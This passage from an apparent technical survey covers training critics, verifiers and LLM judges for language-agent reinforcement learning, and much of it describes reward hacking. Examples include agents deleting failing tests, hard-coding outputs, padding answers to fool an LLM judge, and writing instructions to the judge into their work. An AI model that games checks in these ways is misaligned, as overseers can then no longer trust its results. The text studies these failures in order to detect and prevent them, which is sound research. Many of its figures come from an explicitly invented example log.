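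The last two versions used the same critic as the full method, so the way a policy learns from the critic can matter as much as the critic. Advantage-weighted regression imitates each recorded action with a weight that depends on its advantage. It did worse than the logging agent, probably because it stays close to the log, which has just one action for each screen. A policy gradient also lowers the probability of actions with negative advantages, and its results varied most between runs. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) also found, across offline reinforcement learning more broadly, that the method for extracting a policy from the critic often affected performance more than the method for training the critic.

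### Q-Evolve: staying with recorded actions

Digi-Q relies on the critic's scores for actions that nobody tried on a given screen. *Self-evolving LLM Agents with In-distribution Optimization* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents Q-Evolve, which avoids this by training both the critic and the policy on the same recorded steps.

Each round starts with a log of expert demonstrations and the agent's own attempts. A program adds penalties for actions that are badly formatted (−0.3), invalid (−0.2) or change nothing (−0.1). The critic then trains with a form of implicit Q-learning that gives more weight to successful attempts and to steps near the end, where the target depends less on other estimates. According to a Papernotes summary of the paper, the last step of a success counts about three times as much as the first step of a failure.

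The critic then assigns each recorded step an advantage that combines several steps of evidence:

$$A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\gamma A_{t+1}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

The advantage uses only the next state's estimated value when $\lambda = 0$, and all the rewards that followed when $\lambda = 1$. The calculation leaves out the small penalties, so the policy learns from task success alone. The policy update raises or lowers the probability of each recorded action according to its advantage, within limits that are looser for decreases than for increases. The agent then collects new attempts for the next round, which makes Q-Evolve an iterated offline method.

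On ALFWorld, the household game, a 7-billion-parameter model using Q-Evolve scored 90.7 on familiar layouts and 89.6 on new ones, compared with 60.0 and 67.2 for plain imitation. The best earlier method, *QLASS* (2025), scored 77.9 and 82.8. *QLASS* uses estimated action values to choose steps while the agent works, and it needed about 600,000 steps in the environment, compared with 20,000 for Q-Evolve. Q-Evolve's gains over *QLASS* were much smaller on WebShop (0.2 points) and SciWorld (1.0 to 3.3 points).

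One ablation supports the emphasis on recorded actions. Papernotes reports that using the critic only to choose among the agent's proposed actions at test time gave scores of 58.6 and 59.0, below plain imitation. One round of the full method scored 87.9 and 86.6. A critic that is reliable on the actions in its log can evidently be unreliable on new ones. *QLASS* shows that choosing actions this way can work, but its critic was trained on far more experience.

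Critics can also be poor at distinguishing useful steps from useless ones, even among the steps they trained on. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) compared the advantages that critics trained online gave to useful and useless steps. The averages differed by 0.41 standard deviations in ALFWorld but only 0.10 in SciWorld, where a useless step was a command that the game rejected. Before training a policy on its critic's advantages, a team can run the same check using steps that a program can recognise as useless.

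### Critics that answer in words

A numerical score can rank two actions, but it doesn't show what is wrong with the worse one. Several newer critics give the agent written feedback instead, but only some of them can be trained on a fixed log alone.

The critic in *Planning without Search* trains entirely offline. Hong and colleagues take a state and the agent's written plan from a recorded attempt, and use a later state from the same attempt as the goal. A small network learns by implicit Q-learning to estimate how likely the plan is to lead to that goal. The network can be small because a language model summarises the history and turns the summary into a list of numbers. Using later states as goals is similar to relabelling attempts with new goals, and it doesn't require attempts labelled as successes or failures.

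When the agent is working, a language model proposes good and bad outcomes that might follow from the current plan, and the network estimates the likelihood of each. In a persuasion task, for example, the network might estimate that an appeal to a charity's credibility has a 40% chance of reassuring the listener and a 30% chance of seeming vague. The agent then uses these estimates to revise its plan. The method doesn't change the agent's weights, so it also works with models available only through a paid API. Hong and colleagues report that it works better than fine-tuning with reinforcement learning or searching through possible futures. However, the percentages are less certain than they look, because a proposed outcome may be unlike anything in the log.

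In *Natural Language Actor-Critic*, Hong, Liu and colleagues (2025) train the critic to write a short summary of what will probably happen after the action in a recorded step. The training target combines the real next state with the critic's own summary of what follows that state, so it is a text version of the temporal-difference target. The model then reads several such summaries, writes a critique, and uses the critique to improve the action in response to another prompt. The policy learns to produce the improved action directly.

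If an agent deletes a test, the critic could write that the suite will pass but the parser will still fail on written months, which an action value couldn't convey. Training can reuse old steps from any policy, so it could in principle run on a fixed log, but Hong and colleagues describe offline learning only as a possibility. The same language model serves as policy, critic and editor, so a misunderstanding in one role is likely to recur in the others.

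*Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues, 2026) introduces Caddie, a method that does not train offline. Caddie pauses an agent at a random step, and a 4-billion-parameter critic writes 16 pieces of advice. The agent, whose weights stay fixed, continues from that step once with each piece of advice, and the critic learns to write the advice that led to success. The critic never estimates a value, so it is closer to an adviser than to a critic in the usual sense.

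The advice raised the agent's success from 21.6% to 46.9% on questions that require combining several passages, and from 23.8% to 49.7% on ALFWorld. Advice from Kimi K3, a much larger model that had no such training, raised the two scores only to 29.1% and 30.2%. The trained critic also raised Kimi K3's own success on the passage questions from 38.6% to 51.0%. Trained critics transferred less reliably to other tasks. One raised a 27-billion-parameter agent's success on simulated retail service from 50.3% to 59.1% but lowered it on web research from 48.8% to 44.5%.

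Training the agent directly on the passage questions worked about as well as training the critic, reaching 49.7%. Adding a critic to that trained agent raised its score to 63.6%, so the critic contributed something that direct training had not. Polezhaev and colleagues warn that on short tasks the critic may learn to solve the problem itself and tell the agent to copy the answer. The critic's reward also depends on an accurate check of the outcome. If deleting a test passes that check, the critic can learn to recommend deleting tests.

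| Method | Critic's output | Trains offline? |
|---|---|---|
| Digi-Q | A value for each proposed action | Yes |
| Q-Evolve | An advantage for each recorded step | Within each round |
| *Planning without Search* | Likelihoods of described outcomes | Yes, and the agent is not trained |
| *Natural Language Actor-Critic* | A written critique | Possible in principle |
| Caddie | Written advice | No |

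### Whether step labels are necessary

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proved that training a critic on final outcomes alone is less of a disadvantage than researchers had assumed. Such training seems wasteful because it provides only a single number for all the steps.

Their method splits the log in two. On the first half, it fits a reward $\hat r(s,a)$ for each step so that the step rewards in each attempt add up to the recorded total. On the second half, it uses $\hat r$ to fill in the missing step rewards, and any offline method can then train on the result. Let $H$ be the number of steps, $n$ the number of attempts, $|\mathcal{R}|$ the number of candidate reward functions and $C$ the coverage ratio for a policy $\pi$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error in the estimated return of $\pi$ is at most a constant times

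$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

$C$ compares how often the policy and the log take single actions in single states. Earlier analyses compared whole trajectories, which can make the ratio exponentially larger. Suppose a task has ten decisions, the log takes the good option half the time at each, and the attempts return to a common state after every decision. For a policy that always takes the good option, the ratio for single actions is 2. Only one logged attempt in 1,024 takes all ten good options, so the ratio for whole trajectories is 1,024.

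Totals can be enough even though errors in the step rewards could cancel out within an attempt. Suppose two ways of starting a task and two ways of finishing it share a middle state, and the log contains all four combinations. If the estimated totals are right for all four, any error must be the same for both starts, and both finishes must cancel it, so the total for any combination is correct. In the date-parser example, the log contains only two of the four combinations. If it recorded only their totals of 0, a reward of 0 for every step would fit, and the joined attempt would get 0 instead of 1.

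The theorem assumes that the attempts are independent samples from one policy, that the true step reward is among the candidates, and that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. The basic version also requires the log to cover every policy that training might choose, while a pessimistic version requires coverage of only the best policy. Logs that mix several agents may violate the first assumption, because an agent that starts well may also tend to finish well.

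The definition of a state is a more serious problem for language agents. Jia and colleagues note that when each state contains the whole history, as in a model that generates text one word at a time, coverage of single actions is no better than coverage of whole trajectories. In the example with ten decisions, the ratio would return to 1,024. Summarising the history, as *Planning without Search* does, may recover some of the benefit if the summaries keep the relevant information.

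The theorem also leaves out factors that depend on the length of the task, and these can be large. In the bound above, doubling the number of steps multiplies the number of attempts required by eight. So the theorem removes one argument for step labels, which is that training without them might need exponentially more data, but they could still save a lot of data in practice. They are likely to be most useful where outcomes don't distinguish better attempts from worse ones, as on the hard tasks where every attempt failed. The ordinary tasks have 900 successes and 2,100 failures, so a team should probably try training a critic on those outcomes before paying for step labels.

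Jia and colleagues also proved that the advantage of any policy can serve as a step reward without changing which policy is best, while the action value cannot. Suppose one repair succeeds in one step with certainty and another spends four steps in states with an 80% chance of success. If the reward at each step is the action value, the total reward is 1 for the quick repair and 3.2 for the slow one, so training favours the slower repair. Advantages avoid this because a step that leaves the chance of success unchanged has a reward of zero.

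### Why the chosen action is overestimated

When a policy picks the candidate with the highest estimate, the likely overestimate grows with the number of candidates. Suppose several candidates all have a true value of 0.5, and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. The estimate for a randomly chosen candidate is correct on average, but the highest of four estimates is too high by 0.10 on average, the highest of 16 by 0.18 and the highest of 64 by 0.23.

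This does no harm if all the candidates are equally good. It becomes gaming when the largest errors belong to bad actions. Suppose that each edit the agent proposes to the date parser is one of three kinds:

- 20% are good edits, with a true value of 0.8 and an estimate of 0.8.
- 78% are poor edits, with a true value of 0.3 and an estimate of 0.3.
- 2% delete the failing test, with a true value of 0 and an estimate of 0.9.

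The critic is wrong about only one proposal in 50. The table shows the results when the agent takes the proposal with the highest estimate.

| Candidates | Choices that delete the test | Average estimate | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| 8 | 15% | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| 64 | 73% | 0.87 | 0.22 |

At first, more candidates help, because the set is more likely to include a good edit. Beyond about eight, the harm from choosing deletions outweighs this benefit. The critic's estimate keeps rising, so a team that watched only its scores would conclude that 64 candidates were best. If a policy were trained to imitate the choices from sets of 16, 28% of its training examples would be deletions, although only 2% of the proposals were.

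In Digi-Q, success improved with every increase in the number of candidate actions, up to 16. The best number depends on how often the critic badly overrates a candidate. Digi-Q's candidates came from a model trained to imitate the logged actions, which limits how unusual they can be, so 16 could be too many with candidates from a different source.

During the critic's training, taking the maximum over actions in the target also passes overestimates back from step to step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an overestimate of 0.05 added at each of ten steps adds up to about 0.33 at the first step. Implicit Q-learning limits this by using only recorded actions, and Digi-Q by averaging over actions instead of taking the maximum.

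### Pessimistic remedies and their cost

In the example with the deleted test, penalizing disagreement among several copies of the critic greatly improves the agent's choices. Suppose the standard deviation of the copies' estimates is 0.1 for ordinary edits and 0.4 for deleting the test, which is rare in the log. Subtracting one standard deviation lowers the scores to 0.5 for deletions, 0.7 for good edits and 0.2 for poor edits. With 16 candidates, the average true value of the chosen candidate rises from 0.57 to 0.78, and the agent deletes the test in about 1% of cases.

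The penalty also lowers the scores of good actions that are rare. Replacing the old parser with a library function might have a true value of 0.95, but if it is as rare in the log as deleting the test, it scores 0.55 after the penalty and ranks below an ordinary good edit. Using several copies also takes more computation, though this matters less when only a small network on top of a frozen model needs training.

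A second remedy is to take fewer candidates or to exclude those that a model trained to imitate the log would rarely produce. With four candidates, the agent deletes the test in only 8% of cases, but in 37% of cases all four are poor edits. Q-Evolve goes further and trains only on recorded actions, so any better actions must come from the next round of attempts.

The critic's loss can also include a term that lowers the values of actions the policy might choose relative to those of logged actions. Bai and colleagues cite earlier work that needed such a term, along with multi-step targets, to train large critics stably. They chose a frozen model partly to avoid that complexity. The added term can make values too low to read as expected rewards, which matters if the team wants to use them for anything besides ranking actions.

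None of these remedies corrects a false reward in the log. On the invented log's hard tasks, the judge accepts 154 of 1,000 attempts, although only 50 succeeded. A critic trained on those verdicts would estimate the average chance of success at the start of a hard task at about 15%, when it is really 5%. If the judge consistently accepts attempts that delete a test, every copy of the critic will learn to assign a high value to deleting tests. Their estimates will then be similar, so the penalty for disagreement will be small.

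## Combining the roles with executable verifiers

Critics, annotators and policies all inherit the errors in the verdicts they train on. An executable verifier can correct many of these errors, because it tests the result and ignores how persuasive the record looks. Suppose the team saved the final repository from each of the 4,000 attempts in the invented log and has tests for every task. It can combine the test results with a language model's scores in four ways:

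- Joint acceptance: the team keeps an attempt only if the verifier and the judge both accept it.
- Grading within a verdict: the verifier decides whether an attempt succeeded, and the model only ranks or grades attempts with the same verdict.
- Model as fallback: the verifier decides whatever it can check, and the model decides the rest.
- Calibration: the team uses the verifier's results to set the model's threshold or to train it.

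### How verifiers fail

A verifier rejects valid work when its rule is narrower than the task. In tests by Lù and colleagues, the web benchmarks' own rules missed 44% of successes for this reason. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes another case, from a benchmark of tasks on a simulated smartphone. The verifier compares each action that changes something with a reference list, so an attempt fails if the agent sends a message through a different app from the one listed. The benchmark avoids most such cases by stating the user's wishes precisely, but real requests are often vaguer.

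An incomplete check makes the opposite error and accepts bad work. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied this with logic puzzles about eastbound and westbound trains. The model has to find a rule, such as that trains with a red car go east. The usual check tests only whether the answer gives the right direction for the trains in the puzzle, so a list of the eastbound trains passes. A stricter check applies the same answer to a copy of the puzzle with the trains and cars renamed, where a real rule still works but a list of names doesn't.

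GPT-5 Nano often relied on such shortcuts when the puzzles became hard. Each level of difficulty had 250 puzzles:

| Difficulty | Passed both checks | Passed only the weak check | Precision of the weak check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 99% | 0% | 100% |
| Easy | 74% | 15% | 83% |
| Medium | 12% | 59% | 17% |
| Hard | 3% | 74% | 4% |

If a team filtered this model's answers with the weak check, nearly all the resulting training examples for the hard puzzles would be bad. The full GPT-5 model took a shortcut in only four of 1,000 puzzles, and older models such as GPT-4o never did.

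Helff and colleagues also trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model online, each with a different check as its reward. For the copy trained with the weak check, the scores from the two checks began to diverge after about 250 training steps, and by step 500 the weak check's score was about 3.5 points higher on a scale with a maximum of 10. The gap stayed near zero for the copy trained with the stricter check. Because the two runs differed only in the check, the check must explain the gap, though the experiment covered just one kind of puzzle and one small model.

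Running the date parser's tests with different dates is equivalent to renaming the trains. Code that returns memorised answers for the original dates would fail. A team using offline reinforcement learning can add such tests at any time before training and rescore every saved repository.

Teams without tests often ask a language model to write them, so the model's errors enter the verifier. *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh et al., 2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write tests for software issues. Most of its tests either passed on the buggy code or failed on the correct fix. For a small group of issues, up to 10% of the tests passed on a wrong fix and failed on a correct one.

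### Requiring both to agree

In the invented log, 50 attempts at hard tasks succeeded and 950 failed. The judge still has a recall of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.12. The verifier, whose tests are good but incomplete, has a recall of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 0.05.

| Filter | Successes kept | Failures accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 40 | 114 | 26% |
| Verifier alone | 48 | 48 | 50% |
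| Both, independent errors | 38 | 6 | 87% |
| Both, half of the verifier's false passes also fool the judge | 38 | 24 | 62% |
| Both, all of the verifier's false passes also fool the judge | 38 | 48 | 44% |
| Both, independent errors, verifier recall of 0.56 | 22 | 6 | 80% |

If the verifier and the judge make independent errors, requiring both to accept is far better than using either filter alone. If every failure that passes the tests also passes the judge, requiring both is worse than using the verifier alone, because the judge then removes ten successes and no failures. A narrow verifier rejects many successes, so with a recall of 0.56, about what the web benchmarks' rules achieved, only about 22 of the 50 successes pass both filters.

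The earlier formula for precision extends to two filters. Let $p$ be the share of attempts that succeed, $R_v$ and $F_v$ the verifier's recall and false-positive rate, and $R_j$ the judge's recall among the successes that pass the verifier. Let $q$ be the share of the verifier's false passes that the judge accepts. Then

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{R_v}{F_v}\cdot\frac{R_j}{q}.$$

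Adding the judge raises precision only if $q$ is smaller than $R_j$, which is 0.80 here. The judge's overall false-positive rate of 0.12 doesn't determine $q$, because the failures that pass the tests are not typical failures.

The errors of tests and judges probably overlap. If the tests omit a case that the agent's fix doesn't handle, the agent's own test run also passes, and the judge reads a record that ends with passing tests. The judge is more likely to catch hard-coded answers, which are visible in the code. Removing the test output from the judge's copy of the record should reduce the overlap, since the judge then has to assess the code itself.

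The team can measure $q$ by having people check attempts that pass the verifier. Only about 95 attempts pass on the hard tasks, so people could read them all and would not need the judge for those tasks. In a larger log, they would check a sample. Running the tests first also saves money, because the judge reads only the 1,055 attempts that pass instead of all 4,000.

Requiring both the judge and the executable verifier to accept an attempt helps most on tasks that no attempt solved. There are roughly 60 such hard tasks, and relying on the judge alone would make about 43 of them look solved. Requiring both to accept lowers this to three or four if their errors are independent, but only to about 24 if the judge accepts every incorrect attempt that passes the verifier.

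Rejection by one filter is weak evidence of failure. If the filters' errors are independent, requiring both to accept an attempt rejects 12 of the 50 real successes. Filtered fine-tuning only loses those examples, but DPO could use them as the rejected half of a pair and train the policy away from good behaviour. The team can avoid most of this by taking rejected examples only from attempts that both filters reject. The hard tasks produce about 795 such attempts, of which fewer than one on average is a real success. The training data then excludes the roughly 162 attempts on which the filters disagree.

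### Grading attempts with the same verdict

Tests often can't rank the attempts that pass them. Jain and colleagues found that, for most issues in their experiments, fewer than 20% of the generated tests distinguished the top-ranked correct fixes from the top-ranked incorrect ones. They therefore combined the tests with a 14-billion-parameter reward model trained on successful and failed attempts to predict whether an attempt was correct.

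The reward model first picks a shortlist of attempts at each issue. From this shortlist, the method keeps the attempts that do best on the project's existing tests. Each remaining attempt $k$ then gets the score

$$s_k = (\text{number of generated tests passed}) + P_k, \qquad 0 \le P_k \le 1,$$

where $P_k$ is the reward model's estimate that the attempt is correct. Since the number of tests is whole, $P_k$ in practice only breaks ties. The shortlist gives the reward model some further influence, and Jain and colleagues think it helps by excluding wrong fixes that faulty tests would favour.

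They had a 32-billion-parameter agent attempt each issue in SWE-bench Verified 26 times and used different methods to choose one attempt:

| Method | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| A single attempt | 34.4% |
| Reward model alone | 42.8% |
| Tests alone | 43.7% |
| Reward model and the project's existing tests | 47.4% |
| Hybrid without the shortlist | 49.8% |
| Full hybrid | 51.0% |
| A perfect choice | 64.4% |

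The full hybrid gained 16.6 of a possible 30 points over a single attempt. Either part alone gained only about nine, so their errors must differ enough for combining the parts to help.

These figures are for selecting answers at inference, and the researchers did not train a policy on the hybrid's choices. The method always picks an attempt, even for the 35.6% of issues where all 26 were wrong. If a team used it to pick one training example per issue, 49% of the examples would be failures. A training filter also needs an absolute requirement, such as passing every test. To train their agent, Jain and colleagues kept a stronger model's successful attempts, a total of 3,321 trajectories from 2,048 tasks.

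Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4AgenticRL*, used a similar separation in the reward for online training. The outcome $\alpha$ is 1 if the verifier accepts the attempt and −1 if not. Each stage of the work also gets a mark $\beta$, which is 1 if the agent met that stage's goals and −1 if not. The reward for a step is

$$r = \begin{cases}\alpha + 0.5\,\beta & \text{if } \alpha = 1,\\ \alpha + 0.2\,\beta & \text{if } \alpha = -1.\end{cases}$$

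Each step of a successful attempt receives a reward of 1.5 or 0.5, and each step of a failed one receives −0.8 or −1.2, so failures score below successes whatever their stage marks. The stage marks apply only when none of the agent's attempts at a task succeed or at least 75% do, because it is then hard to tell from the outcomes which attempts were better.

A program assigns the stage mark where it can, and a judge assesses only the conditions that need interpretation. An agent could fool that judge, for example by rerunning the same test several times to appear to be fixing and retrying. Another set of programs therefore looks for repeated or empty commands. These programs can only lower the reward, to −1 or less, so the agent can't gain reward by satisfying them. The same approach would work on recorded attempts, since it needs only the log and the verifier's results.

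Programs can also grade failures without a judge. Wu and colleagues based a graded reward on stored verdicts. After offline training with this reward, their 7-billion-parameter model solved 11.54% of competition-level problems within ten tries, compared with 8.22% before training and 6.29% after ordinary fine-tuning. The training made almost no difference on a set of simple problems (64.4% before and 64.0% after). They did not systematically compare reward formulas, so the results are better evidence for training on stored verdicts than for these particular grades.

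### Dense scores for successful attempts

A model can also grade progress within an attempt. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with a prompted judge rather than an executable verifier. The method averages all the scores on a 20-level scale, weighted by the probability the judge gives each, whereas an ordinary judge reports only the most likely score. For example, if the judge gives 16 a probability of 60% and 17 a probability of 40%, the result is 16.4. The full method also averages over several criteria and repeated readings.

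The finer scores matter most when two attempts look similar. A judge compared a correct and a failed attempt at the same database task 100 times. Using whole scores from 1 to 5, it preferred the correct attempt 12 times and tied the other 88. With averaged scores on the longer scale, it preferred the correct attempt 77 times and the wrong one 23 times. Breaking the 88 ties by coin toss would have given about 56 correct choices, so the finer scores added about 21 to what whole scores and a coin toss would achieve.

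To train a simulated robot arm, Kwok and colleagues added the judge's estimate of progress, $\rho_t$, to the environment's own reward:

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{env}} + \lambda \rho_t, \qquad 0 \le \rho_t \le 1.$$

By default, the judge graded steps only in successful attempts, and the environment determined which attempts succeeded. The robot needed about 1.8 times fewer steps in the environment to reach the same success rates, and its final success rate was 76% instead of 69%. In a mathematics experiment, where the judge scored the reasoning in every answer, efficiency improved by a factor of only about 1.1.

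Both experiments collected their data online. The judge scored the robot's attempts before they went into a buffer, but the robot kept adding attempts over 1.5 million steps. A team could score a fixed log the same way, though the size of the benefit might differ. Kwok and colleagues leave agent tasks with many turns to future work.

On those longer tasks, the formula could give slower repairs more reward. If $\rho_t$ rises evenly from 0 to 1 and $\lambda = 1$, a successful four-step repair receives a total progress reward of 2.5, while a 20-step repair receives 10.5. This resembles the problem that Jia and colleagues found with using action values as step rewards. Rewarding the change in $\rho_t$ at each step avoids the problem, because both repairs then receive a total of 1, ignoring discounting.

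### Using a model where no program can check

Some results, such as the wording of an email or a change to documentation, have no executable check. The verifier by Froger and colleagues uses both programs and a language model to check a single attempt. The programs check the order and timing of actions and the parts with one right answer, such as which email the agent replied to. The language model checks only free text, by comparing it with the reference text.

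On 450 human-labelled attempts, this mixed verifier had 0.99 precision and 0.95 recall. The same language model had 0.53 precision and 0.83 recall when it judged everything itself from the same criteria. These figures imply that the model alone accepted roughly a third of the approximately 300 failed attempts, while the mixed verifier accepted one or two. At those rates, precision on the invented log's hard tasks would be about 12% for the model alone and 91% for the mixed verifier. The 91% figure is uncertain because it depends on so few errors, and a false-positive rate of 2%, which is also plausible, would lower it to 71%.

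The gain required reference actions that people had written for every task. Most logs have none, so the team would have to write them or limit the programs to general rules, such as a ban on changing protected files.

An agent trained online against the mixed verifier learned to exploit the part that relied on a language model. In the benchmark's search tasks, the verifier has only the final answer to check, so the verdict depends almost entirely on the model. The agent filled its answers with increasingly complex code-like text that gave the user no useful information, which led the model to accept them as correct. Froger and colleagues added a check on the style of the answer, the same for every task, and report that it stopped this behavior in later experiments.

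The high precision on the 450 attempts would not have revealed this to them, because those attempts came from agents running the benchmark, which had no reason to write such answers. A team that collects data in rounds should therefore look separately at attempts whose verdict depended mainly on the model, because there the policy can gain most by fooling the model.

A log can also mix tasks that have tests with tasks that don't. If half of the invented log's hard tasks had no tests, the verifier would accept about 24 failures from the tested half and the judge 57 from the untested half. About 70% of the accepted failures would come from the untested tasks. The team should record which scorer gave each verdict and set a stricter threshold for the judge when it is the only scorer.

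### Calibrating and training the model on test results

Tasks with tests can provide the data for choosing that threshold, but errors in the tests distort the measurements. On the hard tasks, about 905 attempts fail the verifier, and nearly all of them really failed. If the judge's errors are independent of the verifier's, the judge accepts 12% of these attempts, which matches its true false-positive rate. But only half of the 95 attempts that pass the verifier really succeeded. The judge accepts about 44 of the 95, so its recall appears to be 46% when it is really 80%. Lowering the threshold in response would let in more failures. Measuring recall on successes that people have confirmed avoids this mistake.

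Test results can also serve as labels for training a reward model. In *AgentV-RL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) did the equivalent in mathematics, with known answers in place of test results. They sampled eight solutions per question and kept the questions that had both right and wrong solutions. A language model checked each solution step by step, running Python code for calculations, and gave a verdict. They kept only the checks whose verdict was correct according to the known answer, and fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on 15,000 of them. In further training on 50,000 examples, the model received a reward of +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one.

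The trained model chose among 128 solutions to each problem in MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and 79.0% of its choices were correct. An older reward model with 70 billion parameters reached 55.4%. But the starting model, Qwen3-4B, already reached 72.4% in its reasoning mode, so the method probably added about 6.6 points. As with the hybrid by Jain and colleagues, the model selected solutions at inference.

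This recipe is riskier for code, because a test suite is less reliable than a known numerical answer. If a solution hard-codes the expected outputs and passes the tests, the filter discards any check that correctly identifies the trick, because that check disagrees with the label, and keeps checks that miss it. The reward model would then learn to overlook the same gaming that the tests miss. The team should train only on tasks whose tests people have examined, and should include some confirmed cases of gaming labelled by hand as failures.

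### Choosing an arrangement for each role

When an annotator writes new goals, joint acceptance works well if someone can write a test for each goal. The test should fail on the original repository and pass on the final one, and a separate model should confirm that the goal describes the work. Jain and colleagues built training tasks in a similar way, by having a language model use such tests to write a request for an existing code change. An agent trained on 400 trajectories from these tasks solved 27.8% of the benchmark, compared with 28.0% for one trained on 400 trajectories from real issues. If the annotator marks steps or ranks attempts, it should compare only attempts with the same verdict, so that it can't rank a failed attempt above a successful one.

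Joint acceptance also suits a teacher, because the team can replace rejected successes by running more attempts. If the two filters make independent errors, a teacher that succeeds in 17% of its attempts would give a precision of about 80% with the verifier alone and 96% with both. The judge is worth running mainly because a strong teacher can cheat in ways that pass an outcome filter, so the judge's instructions should focus on cheating. A simulator is a fallback for the missing environment, so real tests should decide success if the team can run them on the final result.

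A reward model benefits most from calibration because it is mainly used on tasks without tests. After calibration on tasks with tests, it can serve as the fallback when tests are unavailable.

A critic should learn from the verifier's results, and its grades should only rank attempts that received the same verdict. On the hard tasks, the verifier passes 9.5% of attempts but only 5% succeed, so a critic trained on its verdicts alone would overestimate the average chance of success. Leaving out the attempts on which the verifier and judge disagree lowers the pass rate to 5.2%, if their errors are independent. Filtering can't correct the critic's estimates for actions that nobody has run, because those actions have no result to test.

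## Testing for gaming before and after training

A judge can have flaws that a policy never exploits, because the policy never produces the outputs that would trigger them. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) used this to predict which flaw a policy would exploit first. Their measure, exposure, is how often the starting policy produces a flawed pattern multiplied by the judge's false-positive rate for that pattern.

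### Predicting the first exploit

The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model online on mathematics problems, with a judge's verdict as the only reward. The judge compared each answer with a reference answer. They tracked 14 kinds of worthless answer that can fool such judges, including lone punctuation marks, bare claims of correctness, text posing as a system message, and opening phrases with no reasoning after them. If the policy writes $N$ answers per training step, a share $p$ of them show the pattern, and the judge accepts the pattern at rate $F$, then

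$$\text{exposure} = N\,p\,F,$$

which is the expected number of rewards that the pattern earns per step. With 256 answers per step, a pattern that makes up 4% of answers and fools the judge half of the time earns about five rewards. One that makes up 0.5% of answers and fools the judge 90% of the time earns about one.

On its own, the policy produced these patterns only 19 times in 174,760 answers. The researchers therefore added them to a short fine-tuning stage before the online training, and varied how often each one appeared independently of how easily it fooled the judge. The policy exploited the patterns in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the pattern it exploited first had the highest exposure, but that pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only six runs and the highest frequency in only two.

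In most of those runs, worthless answers replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than an ordinary dataset would contain. Six other runs used only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and exposure predicted the first exploit in all six. In four of them, the pattern exploited first had the lower false-positive rate (61% against 90%, or 69% against 86%), but the policy produced it about four to six times as often as the other.

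A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether the policy would exploit it. Fine-tuning one judge raised its accuracy on a fixed test from 93.3% to 97.9%. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs but the original in only one. The fine-tuned judge accepted two of the patterns on over 60% of problems, compared with 13% and 37% for the original.

All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the starting model had solved only once or twice in eight tries. The training method rewards each answer relative to seven others on the same problem. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of the eight, an accepted answer gets an advantage of

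$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

That value is 1.9 when the judge accepts 20% of answers and 0.7 when it accepts 64%, which are roughly its acceptance rates on hard and easy problems. A worthless answer that earns a reward therefore affects training much more when few other answers earn one.

### The same calculation for a log

Applying exposure to a fixed log is an inference, because these experiments were online, used a small model and involved single answers to mathematics problems. In offline training, the frequency of a rewarded pattern in the log stays fixed because the policy adds no new data. That frequency multiplied by the false-positive rate still determines how much of the pattern gets through the filter.

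Suppose 20 of the 950 failed attempts at hard tasks in the invented log are gaming. The judge accepts 60% of those 20, 12% of the other 930 failures, and 40 of the 50 successes.

| Attempts at hard tasks | In the log | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 50 | 40 |
| Gaming | 20 | 12 |
| Other failures | 930 | 112 |
| Total | 1,000 | 164 |

Gaming makes up 2% of the hard attempts in the log but 7.3% of the accepted ones. The judge's overall false-positive rate on hard tasks is 13%, and it would be 12% if the judge treated gaming like any other failure, so a team that checked only the overall rate would hardly notice the difference.

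If $g$ is the share of attempts that are gaming, $F_g$ the rate at which the judge accepts them and $A$ the share of all attempts that it accepts, then

$$\text{share of gaming among accepted attempts} = \frac{g\,F_g}{A}.$$

Filtering increases the share of gaming whenever $F_g$ is larger than $A$. On the ordinary tasks, the judge accepts about a third of attempts, so the same 2% share of gaming would rise only to 3.6%. Difficulty therefore affects the share of gaming in the filtered log too, but through the low acceptance rate on hard tasks rather than the size of each reward.

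The formula also applies to each kind of gaming separately. Suppose 16 of the 20 attempts delete a test, and the judge accepts half of them. The other four contain instructions to the judge to accept the work, and it accepts all four. A test of the judge makes the second flaw look worse because the acceptance rate is higher, but deleted tests contribute eight bad trajectories and the instructions only four.

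A share of 7.3% could matter a lot, because about 1% was enough to start gaming in some of the models that Khalifa and colleagues later trained online.

### What sustained optimisation does to a judge

A judge's false-positive rate may be low before training but rise during it. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small policies online on grade-school mathematics against judges of different sizes. The judges saw the problem and the proposed solution but no reference answer. The table shows results on 200 held-out problems before training and after 150 steps. In the last row for each policy, the reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

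| Policy | Source of the reward | Judge accepts | Actually correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 1B judge | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| | 3B judge (Qwen2.5) | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| | 7B judge (Qwen2.5) | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| | Correct answers | – | 33% → 32% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 3B judge (Qwen2.5) | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
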